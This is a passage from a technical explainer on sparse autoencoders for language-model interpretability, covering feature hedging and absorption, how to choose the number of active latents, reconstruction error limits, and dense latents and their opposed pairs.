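where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the feature directions, and $q_{\text{on}}$ and $q_{\text{off}}$ are the probabilities that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is on or off. The sign of the difference matches what Chanin and colleagues found in trained SAEs:

| Relation between the features | q_on | q_off | Difference | Feature 2 in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
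| independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| feature 2 fires only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | positive |
| positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | positive, with a weak L1 penalty |
| negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative |

When the features were independent, the offset absorbed feature 2 with a weight of 0.2. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features, where mixing makes the latent fire on additional inputs. When feature 2 fires only with feature 1, or the correlation is negative, mixing adds no firings, and a stronger penalty did not help.

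The amount of mixing can be large. Suppose an SAE has no offsets and uses the same direction to read and write. If feature 1 fires alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on 10%, the error is lowest when the latent is tilted 17° from feature 1 toward feature 2. If the percentages are swapped, the best tilt is 40°, almost an equal mixture.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the shift along random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, the effect was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one SAE, an added latent learned to fire on links to style sheets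 in web pages. The old latent that changed most along this direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing at a low L0 as a version of hedging. Hedging can occur when a feature has no latent. At a low L0, the feature has a latent, but the limit on active latents sometimes prevents it from activating.

### Absorption: a general latent with gaps

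Adding latents reduces hedging but can make absorption worse, in which a general latent such as "animal" does not fire on dogs because the "dog" latent already covers them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced absorption in an SAE with four latents, trained with an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, latent 1 learned the sum of their directions, and latent 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent. The other two latents still matched their features.

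The reconstruction is still perfect, but the L0 falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Latent 0 now misses a fifth of the inputs that contain its feature. Its direction is exactly right, so a researcher who checked only the dictionary would not notice the missed inputs. The zero-error dictionary in the earlier two-feature example has the same form, with one latent for feature 1 and one for the sum.

The same pattern appears in language models. One latent of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised probe, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity, but it fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's tendency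 to name S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. This is good evidence that the "short" latent had taken over information that the model uses.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It also occurred in TopK SAEs, so limiting the number of active latents instead of their total strength does not prevent it in practice.

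The two distortions call for opposite changes in width:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | reconstruction error | pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | one of the features has none | both features have one |
| Features affected | any correlated features | a general and a specific feature |
| Effect of more latents | less hedging | more absorption |

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. The smallest group therefore can't leave a general feature to be reconstructed by a specific latent in a larger group. But each small group is itself a narrow dictionary, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that the two errors can offset each other, because hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it.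 In a test with one general and three specific features, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 in the training loss almost removed both errors. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features.

### More features than dimensions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated their tests with overlapping features. In the five-feature test, they used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 now damaged the SAE too badly. The latents again picked up positive or negative components of feature 0, depending on the correlation. In the larger test, they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was still roughly lowest at the true L0. This is only mild superposition, with 1.25 features per dimension, whereas an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b has 14 latents per dimension.

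*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or 21 per dimension, and an average of 34 active at once. The features fire at very different rates, with random correlations between them. Two thirds of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

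No type of SAE recovered the features cleanly at any L0 from 15 to 45. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature, using F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most inputs with the feature and on few without it. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. A probe is a linear readout with a threshold, much like the encoder of a single latent, so the form of the encoder cannot explain most of the gap. Unlike the probes, an SAE has to find the features without labels, and with too few latents, its training objective favors mixing them.

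Raising the L0 made latents fire on more occurrences of their features, but also fire more often when those features were absent. No L0 was therefore correct for a dictionary this narrow, unlike in the test with 50 features and 50 latents.

SAEs that use matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but were poor at recovering features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. Other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, which apparently lets it use chance overlaps to reduce the remaining error. So although matching pursuit preserved Qwen3-4B's predictions better than TopK did in Vompa's experiment, its latents were not necessarily closer to the model's features.

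An SAE can fail to recover the features even when its width and L0 are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered them almost perfectly in one of the two versions of the data, so at least that version contained enough information to recover them.

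That test is exceptionally hard because the quantity k log(m/k) from compressed sensing is about 101, roughly equal to the number of dimensions. Even with a known dictionary, basis pursuit could recover the active features only if the constant multiplying that quantity were about 1. The failures are a reason not to rely on explained variance, but they don't show that SAEs fail as badly on language models, whose activation vectors usually have far more dimensions.

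Researchers can also use known features to test evaluation methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data with deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect SAE built from 4,096 true directions and their exact activations. A useful benchmark should at least rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

### How far artificial features resemble real ones

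Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when the activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model, whose activations may not have that structure. This argument assumes that the artificial data are easier than real activations in every important respect, but they could be harder if, for instance, their features overlap more or fire more often than those of a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap in their benchmark is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, but nobody knows how many features such a model has.

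The case for hedging and absorption is stronger, because the expected signs of both also appeared in language models. However, the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. David Chanin co-wrote the papers on absorption, hedging, L0 and SynthSAEBench, and all four use the same software library.

Every feature in these tests is also a single direction with a variable strength. Some properties in language models don't fit this description, such as those that researchers have found arranged in a circle. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so no single latent can represent it. The tests therefore don't show how many latents an SAE should use for such a property, or how to define the true L0.

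## How many features are active per token in language models

In a language model, unlike in artificial data, nobody knows how many features are active on a token. Researchers can only count how many latents of a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) fire, and that count depends mainly on the sparsity level chosen for training.

### Published L0 values are settings

The SAEs in this table differ by a factor of 16 in L0 and more than 10,000 in width. The widest is one of three that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, all of which averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token.

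| Model | Trained by | d | m | L0 | Share of latents active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | 768 | 2,048 | 512 | 25% |
| GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | 768 | 32,768 | 32 | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | 768 | 131,072 | 32 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 small | Gao and colleagues | 768 | 2 million | 32 | 0.002% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | not public | 34 million | below 300 | below 0.001% |
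| Gemma-2-2b | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 2,304 | 32,768 | about 200, the best of a sweep | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1b | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 2,048 | 32,768 | about 200, the best of a sweep | 0.6% |

The four SAEs for GPT-2 small have an L0 of either 32 or 512, although they all describe the same layer of the same model. Gao and colleagues chose these values themselves by setting k in their TopK SAEs. With an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, the trainer sets L0 indirectly, through the sparsity penalty. A published L0 of 32 therefore shows that 32 latents can reconstruct the activations to some accuracy, not that the network has 32 active features.

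The last column is also a little misleading because some latents never fire. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the Claude SAE were alive, so the active share of live latents could be as high as 0.0025%. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of the latents in their own SAEs died without countermeasures, but only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents that used them.

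Most public SAEs have a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at SAEs that are in both SAELens, a software library, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most of the SAEs with a listed L0 had a value below 100, and such values were common even for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think these values are too low.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Their evidence comes from training many BatchTopK SAEs that differ only in L0. The SAEs have 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of text, with three runs for each L0.

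The main test was sparse probing, which means training a classifier to predict a labeled property of text from a few latents, 16 in some of these tests. A few latents are enough if the property has a latent of its own, but the classifier does worse if the SAE has spread the property over many latents or mixed it with others. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks.

In both models, the probing score peaked at an L0 of around 200. The similarity measure $c_{\text{dec}}$, which had identified the right L0 on artificial data, was harder to interpret here. It had a clear minimum for Llama, but for layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range of L0, with its lowest point somewhere in that range, and rose sharply at low L0. In both models, the probing peak coincided with the "elbow", the point just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply as L0 decreases.

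This weakens the agreement between the two measures. The minimum indicated the right L0 on artificial data, but on Gemma a researcher has to use the elbow instead, and would find it hard to know that without the probing scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out a wrong L0, and they note that it also tracks probing imperfectly at high L0.

A second sweep, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with a billion training tokens, compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Above that range, the JumpReLU SAEs performed much better in probing than the BatchTopK SAEs. The differences are modest in absolute terms, with F1 scores from roughly 0.78 to 0.84.

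A single L0 may not suit every latent. For several of the layer 12 SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the dot products of training activations with the latents' directions. An SAE that mixes features should give many large positive and negative values, because its latents overlap with whatever features are active. The values were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most were closer still, but the distribution had a separate hump of large positive values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at 750 some latents had become cleaner while others fired too often. A BatchTopK SAE applies the same cutoff to every latent, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each one, which could explain why JumpReLU tolerates a high L0 better.

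The figure of 200 may not carry over to other SAEs, because it comes from a few layers of two small models and mostly from one dictionary width. A narrower dictionary should have a lower L0, as it did on artificial data. An L0 of 80 might therefore be reasonable for an SAE with 4,000 latents but too low for one with a million. The claim that most public SAEs are too sparse is plausible for those of similar width on similar models, but nobody has run the same sweep on most of the others.

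Probing is also biased toward SAEs whose latents match properties people thought of labeling, and Gao and colleagues say their own probing test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Another reason not to rely on such scores is that Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

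### The case for fewer active latents

Gao and colleagues evaluated their GPT-2 small SAEs on several measures at different values of k. Some measures were better at higher k and others at lower k.

In one test by Gao and colleagues, latents were on average easier to describe by token patterns when k was lower and the dictionary larger. For each latent, a program looked for patterns that predict when it fires. The program started with text that activated the latent, cut it down to the shortest ending that still did, and then checked which tokens in that ending it could replace with a wildcard. The resulting pattern was scored on precision (how often the latent fires when the pattern occurs) and recall (how much of the latent's firing the pattern covers). Both matter, since an earlier scoring method gave a high score to the overly broad explanation "stop" for a latent that fired only at the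 end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

The other two measures improved as k rose, up to a point. The first was a probing test with 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a person is alive or works as a journalist. It used only the single best latent for each task, so it was stricter than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, which used a few. When k rose too high, the score got worse.

The second looked at what latents do to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues set one active latent to zero and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed, both at that position and at later ones. If the changes are $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the effective number of affected entries is

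$$\frac{\big(\sum_j |r_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}$$

This count equals N when N entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change. If each latent has a specific function, removing one should affect few entries. Removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of the entries by this count, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the activation vector. The effects became more specific as k grew, until the trend reversed at k = 512.

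That reversal is consistent with the peak near 200 in Gemma and Llama. GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions, so 512 active latents equal two thirds of d, compared with about 9% for 200 active latents in Gemma-2-2b. With 512 active, many latents in GPT-2 small fire on a large share of tokens.

The token-pattern result is harder to reconcile with the other two. It could mean that latents become less coherent as k rises. But the method can only find very simple patterns, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so a latent for an abstract property that appears in many different wordings would also score badly. A low L0 may favor latents tied to particular words, which are easy to describe but not necessarily closer to the features the network uses. The highest score isn't always a good sign either. The SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 was easy to describe because many of its latents fired on so many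 tokens that a crude pattern could predict them.

Gao and colleagues also tested both concerns together. They replaced each latent's activation with the value its token pattern predicted, rebuilt the activation vector from these values and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it. GPT-2's predictions suffered less with larger and sparser SAEs. A low L0 is therefore better for explaining as much of the model as possible with simple rules, though a higher one is probably better for finding a latent that detects a particular concept.

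### Rules for choosing the number

The training loss alone can't settle how many features are active per token. For an L1 SAE with a fixed penalty weight λ, minimizing the loss does lead to a particular L0, but λ sets how much error counts as equal to one unit of activation, so choosing λ amounts to choosing the L0. In *Update on how we train SAEs*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues changed their training method to lower this loss. A companion post in the same 2024 collection warned that the link between the loss and the usefulness of the latents is imperfect and may break down at larger scale.

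In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a better way to choose a dictionary. They started with measures from information theory but, after quite some time, had found nothing satisfactory. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey took up the idea in 2024 using the principle of minimum description length, under which the best dictionary is the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits.

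A rough calculation shows how this trades L0 against width. Describing one token requires specifying which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out 100 of 32,768 latents takes about 975 bits, and if each strength takes 8 bits, the total is about 1,775. Picking out 70 of a million latents takes more bits per latent, about 1,068 in all, but there are fewer strengths to record, so the total is about 1,628. If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the larger one gives the shorter description. A dictionary that merely lists the data would not automatically give a shorter description, because identifying one entry takes many bits when there are enough entries.

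At a fixed width, going from 200 active latents to 100 roughly halves the description length but also makes the reconstruction worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that comparing SAEs by description length requires them all to reconstruct about equally well, so the method can't choose an L0 for a given width, which is the choice people training SAEs usually face.

Lee and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2025, which sets the number of active latents for each token from the length of its activation vector x. If the active features' directions are perpendicular, the squared length of x is the sum of the features' squared strengths. The rule therefore keeps latents from the strongest down until the sum of their squared activations reaches the squared length of x. If the squared length is 100 and the strongest activations are 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the rule keeps all five latents. For a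 token with the same squared length and activations of 9 and 4.4, it keeps only two.

The rule's weak point is its assumption about the angles between features. Suppose two features with strengths 4 and 3 have a cosine of 0.5. The squared length of their sum is 16 + 9 + 12 = 37, but their squares add up to only 25, so the rule keeps adding latents that aren't needed. With a cosine of −0.5, the squared length is 13 and the rule stops after the first latent. If related features have similar directions, the count will be systematically wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that an extra setting in the method's training loss may influence the L0, and that the method seems to produce a much higher L0 than most people would consider practical.

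They also tried to tune the L0 automatically. Their program starts with a high L0, because an SAE that spends time at too low an L0 may never recover. Every 100 training steps, it changes the L0 a little, checks whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ has risen or fallen, and adjusts the L0 accordingly, with a slight bias towards lower values. This worked very well on artificial data. On language models it needed a lot of manual adjustment, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is almost flat near the best L0, is noisy from step to step, and responds to a change only after many steps.

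### Counts that vary from token to token

All of this treats L0 as one number for the whole dataset, but tokens need not all have the same number of active features. Gao and colleagues think that forcing exactly k latents on every token is probably a mistake, and that fixing only the average, as BatchTopK does, would be better.

There is some evidence that the right number of active features varies from token to token. In GPT-2 small, activation vectors for later tokens were harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues suggest that later tokens have more active features, which seems likely because the model has more context to keep track of. All their experiments used passages of only 64 tokens. If the trend continues in longer text, an L0 that suits those passages would be too low for long documents.

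The first token is an exception. Its activation vector is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers, and it can be reconstructed with very low relative error. Yet replacing it with its reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than replacing other tokens did. Earlier work found that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, uses the first position as a default target, so even a small relative error there could affect everything that follows. A token's reconstruction error is therefore not a reliable guide to how many latents to use for it.

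Gao and colleagues also ran SAEs with a different number of active latents, k, than they were trained with. A TopK SAE improved a little when k was slightly higher than in training, then became substantially worse as k increased further. Training had not made the additional latents useful. Training on a weighted sum of two losses, one with k latents and one with 4k, fixed the problem but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

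These retrained SAEs allowed a direct comparison between fixed and variable counts. One version kept each token's k strongest latents, and the other kept every latent above a fixed threshold, so the number could differ between tokens. At the same average L0, both versions reconstructed the activations almost equally well, which is surprising if the number of active features varies a lot. But the SAEs had learned their directions with fixed counts, and they might have learned different ones if the count could vary throughout training. The test also measured only reconstruction, which on artificial data was a poor guide to whether the latents were right.

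### What the dictionary leaves out

If the L0 were high enough and the dictionary large enough, one would expect the reconstruction to be nearly perfect. In practice it is far from that. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, as a fraction of the error one gets by always guessing the average activation vector:

$$e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-0.017}\,e^{-0.042\,\ln k\,\ln m} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

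The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on m at all, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. Putting in some typical values gives:

| Active latents k | Unexplained, m = 131,072 | Unexplained, m = 16 million | Unexplained, unlimited m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 64 | 37% | 26% | 19% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

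The formula describes SAEs trained until they stop improving. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to do this for the SAE with 16 million latents, so the middle column is an extrapolation. The last column is a larger extrapolation and can't be literally true, since an unlimited dictionary could contain a direction for every possible vector. The formula applies only while k is much smaller than d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. Still, within the range where the formula fits, quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the remaining floor by only about a tenth.

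The damage to the model's predictions looks tiny or serious depending on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model kept 98.2% of the improvement in its prediction loss over a version with those activations set to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the activations to zero ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. By that measure, the reconstruction was missing a good deal of what the model had learned.

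Some of the error has nothing to do with the number of latents, so a higher L0 would not remove all of it. Gao and colleagues kept the directions of the latents active on each token and adjusted only their strengths to fit the activation vector as well as possible. This noticeably reduced the error for both ReLU and TopK SAEs and improved the model's predictions. The encoder had selected usable latents but given them the wrong strengths, as in the plane example with three directions.

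Some of the remaining error may not consist of sparse features at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, which found that SAE errors may be partly nonlinear, meaning that they don't behave like a sum of directions the SAE failed to include. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to nearly random noise. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on random vectors in 768 dimensions. Making the dictionary ten times larger reduced the error by about 9%, compared with about 45% for activations from GPT-2 small. Even a modest amount of noise in real activations would therefore look like a lower limit on the error, because no dictionary of practical size could remove much of it.

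The rest presumably comes from features that the SAE leaves out, either because they have no latent or the limit on active latents excludes them. Larger models seem to have more of these features. With k fixed at 32, Gao and colleagues needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family, and adding latents reduced the error less.

The number of active features missing from an SAE's reconstruction depends on how strong they are. Suppose an SAE explains 80% of an activation vector's squared length with 100 equally strong latents, and that all the feature directions are perpendicular. If the missing 20% comes from features of the same strength, there are 25 of them, and the true count is 125. If they are a fifth as strong, each contributes 1/25 as much squared length, so there are 625 of them and the true count is 725. If the missing 20% is noise, the true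 count is 100, and an SAE with a higher L0 would reduce its reconstruction error by using the extra latents to fit noise.

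## Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Theorems about sparse recovery assume that each feature is usually off, but some latents in trained SAEs fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. When a mostly sparse code contains a few of these dense latents, researchers disagree about whether they are faults of training or match something in the network. Sparsity can no longer determine the dictionary if the code is dense throughout.

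### When the whole code is dense

An SAE that may use k latents on every token can learn the k directions along which the activations vary most, much as principal component analysis (PCA) would, and use those same k latents every time. In GPT-2 small, where the activations have d = 768 dimensions, this solution is poor at k = 32 because it leaves 736 dimensions unexplained, but at k = 512 it misses only the 256 directions with the least variance. Gao and colleagues expected this solution to become competitive as k approaches d, so they looked for it.

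"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures the average density of the d densest latents in each SAE, divided by L0, where d is the dimension of the model's activations. Multiplying this by d gives the share of all firings that come from those latents. If an SAE with 32,768 latents used them all equally often, the 768 densest would account for 2.3% of firings, while in a PCA-like solution they would account for all of them. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear around k = 256 and were much clearer at k = 512. At k = 512, reconstruction error also became much less sensitive to dictionary size, and many of the trends relating error to k bent. Probing scores also got worse at k = 512, and the effects of single latents became less specific.

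The uniqueness theorem for a known dictionary gives a reason to expect problems in this range. Any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the theorem can guarantee unique k-sparse descriptions only up to k = 384. At k = 512, the subspaces spanned by any two sets of 512 latents share at least 256 dimensions, and every vector in the overlap has two descriptions. This limit doesn't explain why dense solutions already appeared at k = 256.

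Later evidence supports part of this. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweep on Gemma-2-2b, some latents already seemed to fire too often at an L0 of 750. That is about a third of the layer's width, the same fraction as an L0 of 256 in GPT-2 small, though the match may be a coincidence. The sweep showed that latents get worse at a high L0, but it didn't show that they turn into principal components.

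### The case that dense latents are faults

At a low L0, only a small part of the dictionary is dense. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents by hand in SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with different settings, and the same ones kept turning up:

| Density | When the latent fires |
|---|---|
| about 40% | more and more strongly later in the passage |
| about 35% | more and more strongly earlier in the passage, except on the first token |
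| about 30% | at a strength of about 14.7 on the first token, and much more weakly on others |
| about 20% | most strongly on repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess notation |

These descriptions fit the strongest activations, but many of the weaker ones look unrelated. Gao and colleagues suspect that the first-token latent's weak activations are just interference.

Gao and colleagues also found pairs of latents among the ten densest whose directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity close to −1. The first-token and repetition latents both seemed to have an opposite in every SAE, and the less dense latent in a pair always seemed uninterpretable. The researchers conjecture that these pairs result from a failure of optimization. For example, if the repetition latent fires at strength 3 on a token that needs only 1, its opposite can fire at strength 2 to cancel the excess.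 The reconstruction is then correct but uses two latents instead of one.

Other researchers have also found dense latents hard to interpret. EleutherAI, a research group, had a language model write explanations for more than 7,000 latents from two SAEs and tested how well each explanation predicted when its latent fired. Latents whose explanations predicted poorly fired more often.

### A penalty on frequent firing

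If dense latents are faults, a different training loss might remove them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025). They observed that the usual sparsity penalty for these SAEs depends only on L0, the sum of the densities $p_i$. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1% of them. If the dense latent reduces reconstruction error more than those 500 would, training will keep it.

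Their modified penalty adds a term that grows with the square of each density:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

For latents much rarer than $p_0$, this penalty is almost the same as the old one. If $p_0$ is 10%, the penalty is now 3λ for the latent with a density of 50% and 0.505λ in total for the 500 rare latents. Using only the squared term would be simpler, but it would put too little pressure on very rare latents. With the mean density fixed, minimizing the squared term also minimizes the variance of the densities, so it would remove the rarest latents as well as the densest.

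Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction error was slightly higher than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same L0. The modified SAEs still compared favorably with TopK SAEs and with Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

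It is less clear whether the latents became more interpretable. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to estimate the latent's activations on new text. Each latent's score was the correlation between the estimated and true activations. The scores showed no clear pattern when all latents were weighted equally. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by how often it fires, because otherwise an SAE could score well by using nearly all its latents for pairs of adjacent tokens, even if a few uninterpretable dense latents did the reconstruction. With this weighting, the modified SAEs tended to beat the standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Above a certain L0, the modified SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

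Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. It might split one dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, and they had not tested steering or probing. A reader of the post objected that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them would raise the scores while moving the dictionary further from the network's own features. Smith and colleagues replied that this was plausible and that they had shared the method as a proof of concept.

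The same reader pointed out that the standard penalty is at least connected to description length, while a penalty on the spread of densities has no comparable justification. The new penalty can even lead to longer descriptions. Recording whether a latent with a density of 50% is on takes one bit per token, while doing so for 500 independent latents with a density of 0.1% takes about 5.7 bits. Both options add 0.5 to L0 and require recording the same average number of activation strengths.

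### Removing the dense subspace

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from every activation vector and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, the new SAE should have learned a new set of them.

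Dense latents are those that fire on a large share of tokens. A second sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on activations with the subspace of the dense latents removed, learned very few of them. A third SAE, trained with the subspace of an equally large set of sparse latents removed instead, still learned many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled early in training, so longer training did not reduce it.

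This is good evidence that the dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation space, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature. The dense subspace probably contains much more of the activations' variance than the sparse one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of density and variance. A direction could also have large values on most tokens because many rare features have a component along it. Removing that direction would then eliminate the dense latents even though no feature was dense. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The last layer is also unusual, since the number of dense latents rises in the final two layers of this model.

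### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Sun and colleagues found opposed pairs too, and measured how common they are. For latent i, they computed the cosine similarity of its encoder direction with that of every other latent, did the same for the decoder directions, and multiplied the two:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos\!\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i, w^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot \cos\!\big(w^{\text{dec}}_i, w^{\text{dec}}_j\big)$$

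In practice, scores close to 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1, although two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1. Most latents with a density above 30% scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma and for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma.

Their explanation is that the two latents together represent one direction whose coefficient can have either sign. Most SAE latents cannot be negative, so if a quantity t varies around zero along a direction w, the SAE has to write

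$$t\,w = \max(t, 0)\,w + \max(-t, 0)\,(-w)$$

One latent fires when t is positive and the other when it is negative. Gao and colleagues' explanation, cancellation, requires both latents to fire on the same token, so researchers can check which explanation fits a given pair. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the larger study, reports that most dense latents have an opposite that never fires on the same token as they do. Cancellation cannot explain those pairs, but it could still explain some pairs in GPT-2 small if their latents fire together.

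Dorrell shows when an optimal dictionary would contain such a pair. He considers an SAE with an L1 penalty, trained on data that vary along a single direction. When the penalty is small, the SAE reconstructs the data almost exactly, and the total activation is the sum of the distances between the data points and the decoder's offset. This sum is smallest when the offset is at the median. If more than half of the tokens have the lowest value, that value is the median, all other data lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, data lie on both sides of the offset and the SAE needs two opposed latents. More than two latents never help, even if a cluster of points lies far from the rest.

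Suppose a feature has strength 0 on 40% of tokens, 1 on 30% and 2 on 30%. With an offset of 0, one latent fires on 60% of tokens and the average activation is 0.9. With the offset at the median of 1, the average activation falls to 0.7. One latent now fires at strength 2, its opposite fires at strength 0, and neither fires at strength 1. The SAE therefore represents a single feature that is never negative as a pair of latents. One member of a pair is often uninterpretable, possibly because it only indicates that the feature's strength is below its median.

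Each side of a median contains at most half of the tokens, which agrees with the observation that dense latents fire on at most about 50% of tokens. But the proof covers only a single direction with an L1 penalty, whereas Sun and colleagues used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then tried to find out what the dense latents represent. For each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they took an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They used automated tests to sort the dense latents into six classes.

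Position latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's direction and measured the projection's rank correlation with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the beginning of the text. They counted a latent as a position latent if the absolute value of the correlation was above 0.4. One position latent in layer 5 responds at the start of paragraphs and is unaffected by extra newlines inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because periods and newlines tend to occur together, and a latent may be a mixture of both. The class is still plausible, because position matters to every prediction and Gao and colleagues' two densest latents in GPT-2 small also track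 it.

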